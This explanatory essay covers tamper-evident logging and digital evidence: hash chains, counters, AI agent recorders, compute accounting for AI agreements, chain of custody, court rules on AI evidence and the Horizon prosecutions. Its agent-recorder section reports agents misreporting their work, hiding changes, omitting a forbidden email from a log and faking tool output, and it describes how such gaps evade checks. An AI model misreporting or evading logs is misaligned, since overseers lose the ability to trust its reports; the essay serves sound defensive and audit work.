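Company logs have the same gap. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm's AI agent sends emails. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments for the month, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

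Zhao proves that no signature, hash chain or checkpoint on the entries a party hands over can show that it handed over all of them. If an agent sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced had it never sent the email, so no check on the log alone can distinguish the two cases. The reader needs information from outside the log, such as the expected number of entries or someone else's record of the same events.

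### Schedules, counters and "nothing to report"

A fixed schedule sets how many readings to expect, such as 1,440 a day from monitor 417. The city has to publish the schedule in advance, or it could explain any gap afterwards as planned maintenance. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI systems, applies this idea to categories of evidence. Before the system starts, its operator signs and publishes a list of the channels that will be recorded and the known ones that won't. An investigator can then tell missing evidence from evidence that nobody arranged to collect.

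A counter shows where a loss occurred. Each reading that monitor 417 signs includes a number one higher than the last, so a deletion leaves a gap in the numbering. The number must be part of the signed data; otherwise, the operator could renumber the remaining readings. The monitor should keep the counter in its secure element, in memory that survives a power cut and only allows the count to increase.

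*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured two weaknesses of counters by simulating losses from the logs of AI agents. When records disappeared one at a time, an estimate based on the counter gave a range that contained the true total in 94% of trials, but when 12 consecutive records disappeared together, the range never contained it. This is probably because a missing number shows up only between two surviving records, so Theodoro had to estimate how many were missing at the end of a sequence. A monitor's sequence has no end, so its next reading shows how many went missing before it. The second weakness, which also applies to monitors, is that events can bypass the point that assigns the numbers. When 5% of actions did so, the range contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

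A door switch or a motion-triggered camera doesn't report on a schedule, so silence could mean that nothing happened or that somebody suppressed the message. Such a device can sign a "nothing to report" message every minute, for example "no event since 14:09, last event number 57". An intruder might get the device to sign a batch of these in advance. To prevent that, each message should include the log's latest root hash, which nobody could have known earlier. Even then, the message shows only that the device was running and registered nothing, which would also be true of a camera with tape over its lens.

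### When a gap counts as a finding

Gaps in a record can make an operator's results look better. Suppose a city's air contains 50 micrograms of particles per cubic meter on 27 days of a month and 200 on the other three. The true average is 65. A rule that requires only 27 days of data, like China's, lets the operator leave out the three bad days and report 50.

One remedy is to fill every gap with an unfavourable value, such as the highest reading among the neighbouring monitors. American rules on power-station emissions work roughly like this, and the value a plant must fill in rises as its gaps get longer or more frequent. This gives the operator a reason to keep the monitors running.

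Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a finding separate from the question the log was meant to help answer. In the email case, the firm loses an hour of its approval records while moving to new storage. An auditor cannot conclude that somebody sent an email without approval during that hour, but can report that the firm failed to keep the record.

The city can't investigate every missing reading, because even if 99.9% arrive, 1,440 are missing each day across the network. It could require a signed explanation for any gap longer than five minutes, but an official could then keep each gap just under the limit, so the university should also check when the short gaps occur. If a tenth of all hours are heavily polluted, and 8 of monitor 417's 12 short gaps fall in those hours, the probability of that many by chance is about one in 300,000. The cause could still be innocent, since a heatwave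 can bring both smog and power cuts.

### Monitor 417 goes silent for 40 minutes

Monitor 417 sends reading 80,000 at 14:09 and then nothing until 14:50, so 40 readings are missing. Each message includes the reading number and a count of the monitor's restarts, so the data that arrives at 14:50 narrows down the cause.

| What arrives | What it indicates | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 80,041, then the 40 missing ones | The monitor kept measuring, but its connection failed | Whether the network broke down or somebody jammed it |
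| Reading 80,041, but never the other 40 | The monitor numbered 40 readings that later disappeared | Whether its memory failed or somebody deleted them |
| Reading 80,001, with one more restart | The monitor stopped and took no readings | Whether there was a power cut, a crash or a pulled plug |
| Reading 80,001, with no restart | The monitor was on but took no readings | Whether the software hung or somebody told it to stop |
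| Reading 1 | Somebody reset the counter or replaced the device | Whether the maintenance contractor did so legitimately |

Other records can help explain why monitor 417 stopped. If six neighbouring monitors on the same power line also stopped at 14:10, a power cut is the likely cause, and the electricity company can confirm it. If only 417 stopped, and its cabinet switch registered an open door at 14:08, somebody should ask who was there. But the record is the same whether the plug came loose or someone pulled it without opening the cabinet, and the data can't show whether anyone meant to stop the monitor.

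Late readings are also weaker evidence than the rest. Their signatures are valid, but the log shows only that they existed by 14:50, so somebody who controlled the monitor had up to 40 minutes to invent the first of them. If the 40 readings never arrive, the neighbours' figures can only give an estimate of the air around the lamp post.

The city's server might discard readings after receiving them. Monitor 417 keeps each reading until it gets an inclusion proof, so it would send the discarded readings again. A second log, run by the university, could accept readings that the city refused.

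All this depends on the intruder having no access to the counter. Someone who controls the main board, as in the June break-in, doesn't need to create a gap. They can send 40 plausible readings to the secure element, which will number and sign them, and the sequence will look complete.

### Replacing the key after every entry

Logins, deletions and commands on a server happen at irregular times, and an intruder will want to remove the entries about the break-in. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a defence in 1999, which Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, summarise. It resembles the nightly key change suggested for the air monitors, except that the server changes its key after every entry:

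1. The server starts with a secret key, K0, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy.
2. For entry number j, the server computes a keyed hash of the entry with the current key, Kj.
3. It calculates the next key from the current one with a one-way function, so K(j+1) = H(Kj), and erases Kj.

The trusted machine can recompute every key from K0 and check every entry. This is called forward security.

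Suppose entry 4,990 records a suspicious login and the intruder gains full control just after entry 5,000. The server's memory then contains only K5001. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover earlier keys, so the intruder cannot compute a valid keyed hash for an altered login entry. The intruder can delete entries 4,990 to 5,000 but cannot write replacements, so continuing the log would leave a visible gap.

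The intruder could also delete those entries and end the log at entry 4,989, as if the server had crashed. This is a truncation attack, and the shortened log passes every check. A "nothing to report" entry every minute would help too, because a reader could see when the entries stopped.

Entries written after the intrusion have no protection, whatever algorithm the log uses. The server needs a key for the next entry, and the intruder who controls the server has that key and can calculate all the later ones.

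### Sending entries off the machine at once

As soon as the server writes an entry, it can also send a copy to another machine with different administrators. An intruder on the server then cannot delete the copy. This preserves the content of the entry, whereas forward security only reveals that somebody changed or removed it. The agent transcripts that METR examined had the same protection.

Remote copying needs a working connection. An intruder who breaks in before entries are sent can tamper with them, so it makes sense to protect the queue with forward security as well. Neither method helps with entries made after the break-in, when the intruder can send false ones to the remote machine.

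Some systems send only hashes, in batches, which leaves events exposed for longer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) calculated the trade-off between exposure and cost in *Agent Flight Recorder*, for a system that publishes one hash per batch on a low-cost blockchain. At one event a second, batches of 1,000 leave up to 17 minutes of events that an intruder could still rewrite, and cost about $0.23 per 100,000 events. Batches of ten reduce the period to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

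A crash can lose log entries even when no one has tampered with the log, because operating systems usually hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a median of 0.14 milliseconds to sign and record a decision without waiting for the disk, and 16 milliseconds when waiting for it. Beshane's software therefore issues a signed receipt that shows whether the record was on disk.

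### Where to put the recorder for an AI agent

In documents about their own models, Anthropic and OpenAI have both described cases where agents misreported their work or hid changes they had made. An agent's own account is therefore not enough. Most agents run inside a harness, a program that carries out commands for the model and writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program itself.

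They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs, by leaving out the model's reply or inventing a sentence. The chain still verified every time. Another harness, SWE-agent, lost material without any interference. When the model sent several commands in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records were missing replies for this or a similar reason.

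Careful reading did little to detect altered records. People working in panels of three flagged 37% of subtly altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. Dai and colleagues got far better results by keeping a separate ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and comparing the records with it. On new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

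The recorder's position matters at least as much as its cryptography, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness "an explicit non-goal" of the Agent Flight Recorder, which runs on the same machine as the agent and intercepts its commands. Each entry includes the proposed action, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272.

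*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a separate process on the user's computer that is the only one able to add entries to the log. Recording an action that changes something takes about 1.3 milliseconds. Zhang claims completeness only for actions that the agent submits and that pass checks on its permissions and budget. Blocked attempts leave no entry, although an investigator might care about those most. The agent also runs its own commands and reports the results, which PunkGo records without checking. An agent that faked its output, as in the "SPOOFTEST" trial, could get the fake into the log.

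Oathpost sits between the agent and its tools and decides whether each action may go ahead. It saves each decision to disk before answering, and gives no decision if it cannot save it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crashed database or a full disk. The agents' side received 125,112 decisions, and every one was in the log exactly once. In five further runs, Shaw let the database confirm each entry before it was on disk and then crashed the database, and seven decisions disappeared although every hash chain still verified.

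This guarantee slows each decision. At low load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second on Shaw's laptop. The log also lists only decisions, and in 287 cases the agent's side never received the decision that Oathpost had recorded, so an auditor can't assume from a recorded decision that the action took place. Shaw also assumes that every action passes through Oathpost, but the tests did not check this.

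The operator also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Oathpost can refuse the action, or let it run and save a marker that it ran without a decision. Refusing is safer for a payment, but could cause harm if the agent controls a hospital's ventilation. NovaFabric, another recorder, never delays the agent and drops events if its storage fills up. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports in *NovaFabric* that the recorder captured every expected call to models and to one main type of tool, but only 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios were supposed to produce.

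Moving the recorder further from the agent makes the recorder harder to avoid. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent contacts signs a receipt and publishes the encrypted receipt to a witnessed log. A bank, for example, would sign for each transfer it received. This method covers only services that take part, and it produces no receipt when an agent deletes files on its own computer, because the agent contacts no outside service.

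An entry can also be too incomplete to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

### Estimating what every log missed

An auditor with two incomplete logs can estimate how many actions are missing from both with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the agent's log has 90 actions, the gateway's has 80, and 72 appear in both. The agent's log contains 72 of the gateway's 80, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 98, so about two are missing from both.

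Theodoro tested a version of this on a system whose logging components repeatedly crashed. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. The method needed a record of the final state of the files and data as well as the logs, and without that record it succeeded in only 10 runs.

The method assumes that the missing actions resemble the recorded ones. When Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result indicated the error. Someone who hides particular actions causes this kind of loss, so the method is much better suited to losses from faults than to deliberate concealment.

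### The EU's logging duty

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. An amendment passed in July postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

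The Act does not require hash chains or outside witnesses. Zhao objects that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, so a company could comply with a log that only its own agent writes. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

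### Undeclared computing in an AI agreement

Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would face the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. A state could keep an accurate, tamper-evident log of every permitted training run and still carry out a forbidden one on chips it had not declared.

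The number of chips in a known data centre sets the total chip-hours that its records should account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too little time is left over for a violation. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm the use of 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million. But 17 such centres would have 5.1 million unexplained hours between them, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

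The register itself needs checking. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, or compare the register with separate measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest chips that log their own activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. A power meter helps check that the register is complete because a chip running an undeclared job still uses electricity. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around these technical methods until much more research is done.

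A hidden data centre has no register or meter. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, because few factories make advanced chips and a secret site may be hard to find. Inspectors would compare the number of chips produced with the number they can locate, and use cameras to check that counted chips stay in place. This would miss chips diverted before the counting began, so Baker and colleagues also include protected whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence work. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

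## Storing the originals and documenting who handled them

A hash can reveal that an original was changed, but it can't restore a lost one. If the city's log holds hashes of street-camera pictures and the disk with the only copies of camera 12's pictures fails, every inclusion proof still works, but nobody can use the pictures to see what happened in the street.

Somebody therefore has to keep an intact copy of each original for as long as anyone may need it. The hash makes repairs easier. If an archive has three copies of a picture and they differ, the one whose hash matches the log is the intact one, even if the other two agree with each other.

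### Copies that no single person can delete

Write-once storage no longer requires special disks, because cloud companies offer it as a setting. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, staff with a special permission can still delete a locked file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it before a date fixed in advance, not even the account's owner. The owner can still close the account, however, which deletes the files.

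A second copy in the same account would be lost with the first, so the copies need different owners. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If someone with one administrator's password could delete all three, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the password is stolen and misused that year, the risk is about 1,000 times higher.

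The city could keep one copy, the university a second, and the rival city a third on tapes with no network connection. The outside archives should accept new files but ignore instructions to delete or replace old ones. Otherwise, routine synchronisation would spread the city's mistakes and falsifications to every copy.

### Checking that the copies are still good

Disks and tapes can lose data without warning, so an archive has to reread its files and compare their hashes with the log. If the city stores one file per monitor per day, it adds 365,000 files a year. Suppose 1% of them have gone bad. The probability that 300 files chosen at random are all sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so checking 300 files has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 300 would also be enough for 365 million files. If only 0.1% have gone bad, the archive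 has to check about 3,000 files to have the same chance of finding one.

Sampling is a poor defence against someone who destroys a single incriminating file, because a sample of 300 files has less than one chance in 1,000 of including it. The archive has to read every file to be sure of finding the loss. The city could check a year's files in a year by reading 1,000 a day. If a signed reading takes up 200 bytes, this means reading less than 300 megabytes a day, so the city has no good reason to skip the full check.

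The university should choose the sample at short notice, and the archive should hand over the files themselves, not just their hashes. An archive could copy hashes from an old list even after losing the files.

A file can also pass every check and still be useless because no current program opens it. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, produced the *Berkeley Protocol*, a guide to investigations that use online material. Its preservation aims include being able to display and understand a file as well as prove it authentic. For a raw camera file, that means archiving the software that converts it into a picture, or at least a full description of the format.

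### From seizure to disclosure

Other people also handle the originals, and a court will want to know who they were. The chain of custody documents who held a record, when, and what they did to it. The usual guideline for identifying, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), published jointly by two international standards bodies.

A technician discovered the break-in at monitor 417 on 10 June. The police officer who seizes the monitor's memory card writes down the place, the time, the legal authority, the card's serial number and the technician's name. The officer also has to decide whether to cut the power. Cutting it may erase the intruder's program from working memory, but leaving it on lets the program keep changing files. Neither choice is always right, so the officer records which one they made and why.

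Investigators who collect a social media post have no physical object to seize, and the post may be gone the next day. The *Berkeley Protocol* tells them to save the web address, the page's source code, a capture of the full page, any embedded pictures or video with their metadata, and context such as comments. They also record who collected the material and when.

Next, an examiner connects the card through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the card but not change it, copies every bit, and hashes both the card and the copy. The two hashes should match. The examiner should then put the hash in an outside log or have it timestamped, because an examiner who keeps the only record of the hash could change both the data and the hash. Even a well-protected hash from 10 June can't be used to detect changes the intruder made to the card in May.

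The examiner seals the card in a numbered tamper-evident bag and records the number. When the card changes hands, both people sign for it and note the time, the seal number and the bag's condition. The recipient recomputes the hash before doing anything else with the data.

Analysts open only working copies. They note the hash of the copy they used, the software and its version, and whatever they changed, so that another analyst can start from an identical copy and repeat the work. An access log has to record everyone who opens a file and what they do with it. Fujitsu's early logs of its privileged users did not record what those users did.

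The last step is disclosure to the other side in a court case, where a dishonest party can mislead without altering any files. If the police hold 60 camera files and give the defence only the 40 that suit the prosecution, all 40 will pass verification. A list of all 60 files with their hashes would expose the omission, if the police had recorded it in an outside log before the dispute arose. International courts also expect a file to come with a record of its handling. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* describes the International Criminal Court's protocol, which requires metadata giving the chain of custody in date order, the source, the original author and the recipient.

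### How a break in the chain shows

Under the ISO/IEC guideline, the custody record identifies the item and says who had access to it, when and where. It also says who took the item out of storage, for what purpose and on what authority. If someone could not avoid changing the data, the record names that person and gives the reason. Here is a faulty record for monitor 417's card:

| Time | Entry | Seal | Start of data's hash |
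|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June, 11:20 | Officer Hall takes the card from technician Reyes at the lamp post | A-2207 | None |
| 12 June, 09:05 | Examiner Okoro receives the card from courier Dunn at the laboratory | A-2211 | 7c1e |
| 12 June, 10:30 | Okoro makes a working copy and reseals the card | A-2230 | 7c1e |
| 20 June, 14:00 | Okoro gives the defence a copy | None | 91b0 |

The defence's copy has the wrong hash. Okoro may have sent the wrong file, and can fix this by sending one that matches. The first gap is much worse because nobody accounts for the card for almost 46 hours, no entry records how Dunn got it, and somebody replaced the seal.

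If Hall had hashed the card's contents on 10 June and Okoro had got the same result, the gap would barely matter for the data. This is an advantage over physical evidence such as a blood sample, which cannot be hashed. But Hall did not hash the contents, and the signatures on the readings cannot make up for that because the intruder could get false readings signed.

American judges usually admit evidence despite a gap like this and let the jury decide how much the gap matters. OHCHR warns that courts cannot treat material as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it by unsound methods.

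### How American courts admit electronic records

Since December 2017, two federal rules have let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers a record made by a process or system that produces an accurate result. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that this rule combines an older test for such systems with the certificates already used for business records. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and in practice the certificate states that the copy's hash matches the original's. The city's engineer could use the first rule for monitor 417's readings, and Okoro could use the second for the copy of the card.

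In *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, Joseph stresses that the certificate must set out the certifier's qualifications, the process they followed and the testimony they would give in court, because a bare assertion is not enough. The other side must receive written notice, the evidence and the certificate in advance.

A certificate establishes only that the information is authentic, so the other side can still argue that it is unreliable. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) repeats this point on behalf of the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules. If someone had stuffed cotton in monitor 417's inlet, the city could have the monitor's readings certified as authentic and still lose the dispute over air quality.

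Courts also admit recordings with no technical history, because the party offering one needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The police never found the device that made it. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough to admit the video. The defence pointed to deepfakes in general but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

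The result seems right, but the low threshold has drawbacks. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which a person was indicted in Texas after an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The government had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

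### The stalled rules on AI evidence

The federal committee's draft rule for deepfakes, 901(c), would require a party who calls an item an AI fabrication to first present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who recognises the scene would not ordinarily be enough at this second stage. A signed original with an unbroken custody record would be far more valuable. *Amyda* would probably have the same outcome under the draft, since the defence did not meet the first requirement.

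The committee is holding the draft in reserve because it has found few real cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. This is weak evidence that fakes are rare, because judges count only the fakes that someone challenges.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence acknowledged to be AI output, such as a face-recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. Such evidence would have to meet the same reliability tests as expert testimony. After public comments, the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to AI and added that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert. Under the draft note, judges should ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

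In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised version forward. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Meanwhile, Jeffrey Bellin argues in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

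### England's presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* traces the history. A 1984 Act required the prosecution to prove that a computer had been operating properly, which became difficult as computer evidence became more common. The Law Commission reviewed the rule in 1997, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Since then, the defendant has had to find signs of a fault, usually in records that belong to someone else.

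From that same year until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people based on Horizon's figures, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to its final report. The Post Office and other prosecutors took more than 900 people to court. One was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had blamed Horizon and repeatedly asked for more of its records.

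For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, until the December 2019 judgment found otherwise. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The Inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

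With a tamper-evident log, and checkpoints kept by every branch, a subpostmaster could have shown that someone had edited or deleted an entry. Insertions are harder to expose because an inserted transaction extends the log just as a genuine one does. To make them detectable, each branch terminal would have needed its own signing key that Fujitsu couldn't access, so that a transaction inserted from Fujitsu's offices would lack the branch's signature. Even this would have required outside checks on what the terminals' software signed with the key, because Fujitsu also wrote that software.

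The log would not have caught Horizon's bugs. In 2015 a subpostmaster transferring £8,000 pressed "Enter" several times because the screen had frozen. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000, which left the branch £24,000 short. A signing terminal would have signed all four entries, and the signatures would have verified. A raw record of the key presses and the single barcode she had scanned might have shown what went wrong.

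A tamper-evident log could even have strengthened some of the false prosecutions. Horizon's audit archive already used checksums, and Fujitsu's routine witness statements cited them as a reason to trust the data. The checksums helped to show that nobody had altered the files since archiving, but a court could easily take them as evidence that the sums of money in those files were correct. The archive may also have been incomplete. In February 2026 the Post Office Horizon Inquiry released Fujitsu emails, one of which has "audit archive gaps" in its title.

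A log also could not have forced the Post Office to disclose known faults. The defendants would have needed their own access to the log and an expert to interpret it.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it from January to April 2025, but the ministry's page still listed no outcome in September 2026. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the 1984 rule and the presumption that replaced it are outdated. The UK government worries that making prosecutors prove that every device works would delay trials, including those for rape, which often rely on digital evidence. It has suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates.

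That distinction is sensible, because the victim's phone in a rape case is a very different source from an accounting system owned by the prosecutor. A prosecutor who owns the system should at least have to hand over its list of known errors and its log of privileged access. The courts service has also had a bug in its own system that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

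The Inquiry's chairman no longer feels able to assume that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 is as robust as he had thought. The rest of his report is late, and according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges.

### Police reports that begin as AI drafts

In 2024 Axon, which makes police body cameras, began selling Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in the blanks, edits the text and signs it. The draft is the first interpretation of the recording, which is the raw record.

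The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep this first version after the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Axon did log who had generated a draft and when, but the log did not include the draft's text.

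Suppose an officer files a report drafted by an AI model, and it says that a man reached for his waistband, but the recording has only shouting. If the model invented the gesture, the officer may have overlooked the error. If the officer added it, it may be an honest memory or a lie. Without the model's original draft, the defence cannot tell who added the gesture, and an officer whose report is shown to be false in court can blame the software.

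AI tools that write police reports do make errors of this kind. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to use AI for reports, citing one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A tool being tested in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer reviewing a draft is much more likely to miss a mistaken mention of a colleague than an error as obvious as the frog.

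Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police departments that use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings went into the draft. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

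The law doesn't require departments to protect the draft from later changes or to save intermediate versions. A department could go beyond this very cheaply by sending the draft's hash to an outside log before the officer sees the text. Even the department's own administrators would then find it hard to replace the draft unnoticed.

### Erasing something from a permanent record

Camera 12 photographs people who never agreed to it, and some of them will ask the city to delete their pictures. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for a legal claim. In 2025, the EU's privacy regulators issued draft guidelines that advise against putting personal data in a blockchain if that would conflict with the law. The city follows that advice if it logs only hashes made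 with random values. But the log also keeps the camera number and the time, which might identify someone who passes at the same minute every morning.

Nobody can delete a single picture from write-once storage such as a locked tape. The usual solution is to encrypt each picture before storing it and delete the key later, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Each picture needs its own key. If a camera takes one picture a minute and a whole day's pictures share a key, a request to delete one picture would destroy all 1,440. Separate 32-byte keys for a day's pictures take up only about 46 kilobytes.

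The keys can't go on write-once storage because the city must be able to delete them. It therefore has to keep them in a small, erasable collection, and losing that collection would mean losing the whole archive. Backups reduce that risk, but every backup is another place where a deleted key may survive. The city can log that it deleted a key, but it can't prove that no copy exists. Some archives also encrypt their stored keys with RSA or elliptic curves. If somebody breaks that method in 20 years, anyone who kept the encrypted key and the encrypted picture can still read the picture. Deleting a key also may not always count as erasure in law, since the encrypted data remain.

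Key deletion also gives a corrupt official an easy way to destroy evidence, because deleting a 32-byte key makes all three copies unreadable even though they are under separate control. To prevent this, the city can split each key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and give one each to the university, a court and itself. No holder can then read a picture alone, or destroy one unless another holder also deletes its share. The log should record each erasure and the order that authorised it, so that an erased picture isn't mistaken for a lost or hidden one.

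A picture may show both a witness in hiding who wants it deleted and an assault that a defendant needs to explain. The exception for legal claims will often favour keeping the picture, and the city can then restrict who sees it until the case ends. If the defence or a newspaper has a decrypted copy by then, deleting the key won't affect that copy, and the city can only ask whoever holds it to delete it.

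## Linking processed results and reports to the originals

Hardly anyone will read monitor 417's 43,200 readings for September. People read the monthly average, which no monitor signed. Photographs have the same problem, because cropping a picture or blurring a face gives it a different hash from the one the camera signed. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, gives the example of *The New York Times*, which resizes photos to 2,048 by 1,365 pixels. That leaves about a twelfth of the pixels from a 33-megapixel camera, and a reader who has only the small version cannot check the camera's signature. Succinct, which makes the signing camera app ZCAM, warns developers that both of the app's checks fail on any edited photo.

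A publisher can link a processed result or report to the original data by pointing to the originals, by having every editing tool sign its work, by processing the data in attested hardware, or by proving mathematically that the result follows from a signed original. The reader has to trust different people with each method.

### Publishing references to the originals

The simplest method is to let anyone repeat the calculation. Along with the average, the city publishes a cosigned checkpoint, the positions of the readings in the log, the rule for leaving readings out, and the program it used. The reader doesn't have to trust the city's arithmetic, but does rely on the monitor, the witnesses and an archive that still has the readings. The city also needs to record small details such as the rounding rule, because some software rounds 18.45 to 18.4 and some rounds it to 18.5.

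Suppose the city reports that monitor 417 averaged 20.0 micrograms in September, against a local limit of 22. A residents' group doubts the figure because smoke from a wildfire covered the district for a day and a half. It checks the figure as follows:

1. It fetches the city's checkpoint and confirms that at least five of the seven witnesses cosigned it.
2. It downloads the monitor's September readings with their inclusion proofs. At 200 bytes for a signed reading and at most 928 bytes for a proof, this comes to less than 50 megabytes.
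3. It verifies every signature with the monitor's published key, and every proof against the checkpoint.
4. It compares the reading numbers with the schedule, and finds that 432 of the 43,200 readings are missing.
5. It looks for later corrections in the city's verifiable map and finds none.
6. It runs the city's program and gets 20.0, the published figure. But the program used only 40,608 readings, because it discarded 2,160 readings above 80 as sensor faults.

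The group then recalculates the average without that rule.

| Readings included | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The city's selection | 40,608 | 20.0 |
| Every reading in the log | 42,768 | 23.8 |
| Every scheduled reading, counting the missing ones as 0 | 43,200 | 23.55 |
| Every scheduled reading, counting the missing ones as 100 | 43,200 | 24.55 |

The discarded readings cover 36 hours, and neighbouring monitors also rose above 80 during those hours, so smoke is a much more likely explanation than a fault. The average exceeds the limit whatever values between 0 and 100 the missing readings had. The city falsified nothing and its sum was correct, so the two sides can now argue about the rule. If the city logged that rule in August, it applied a poor rule consistently, but if it logged the rule in October, it may have tried several and picked the one with the lowest result.

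### An edit history signed by each tool

The city can publish its air readings, but a newspaper may be unable to publish an original photograph that shows a witness. C2PA addresses this with a signed history of the photo. In an example from C2PA's guidance for developers, a newspaper's media desk opens a signed photo, crops it and darkens the edges. The editing program then writes and signs a new manifest that names the camera's photo as the parent and lists both edits. If the desk combines several pictures, the manifest lists them as components.

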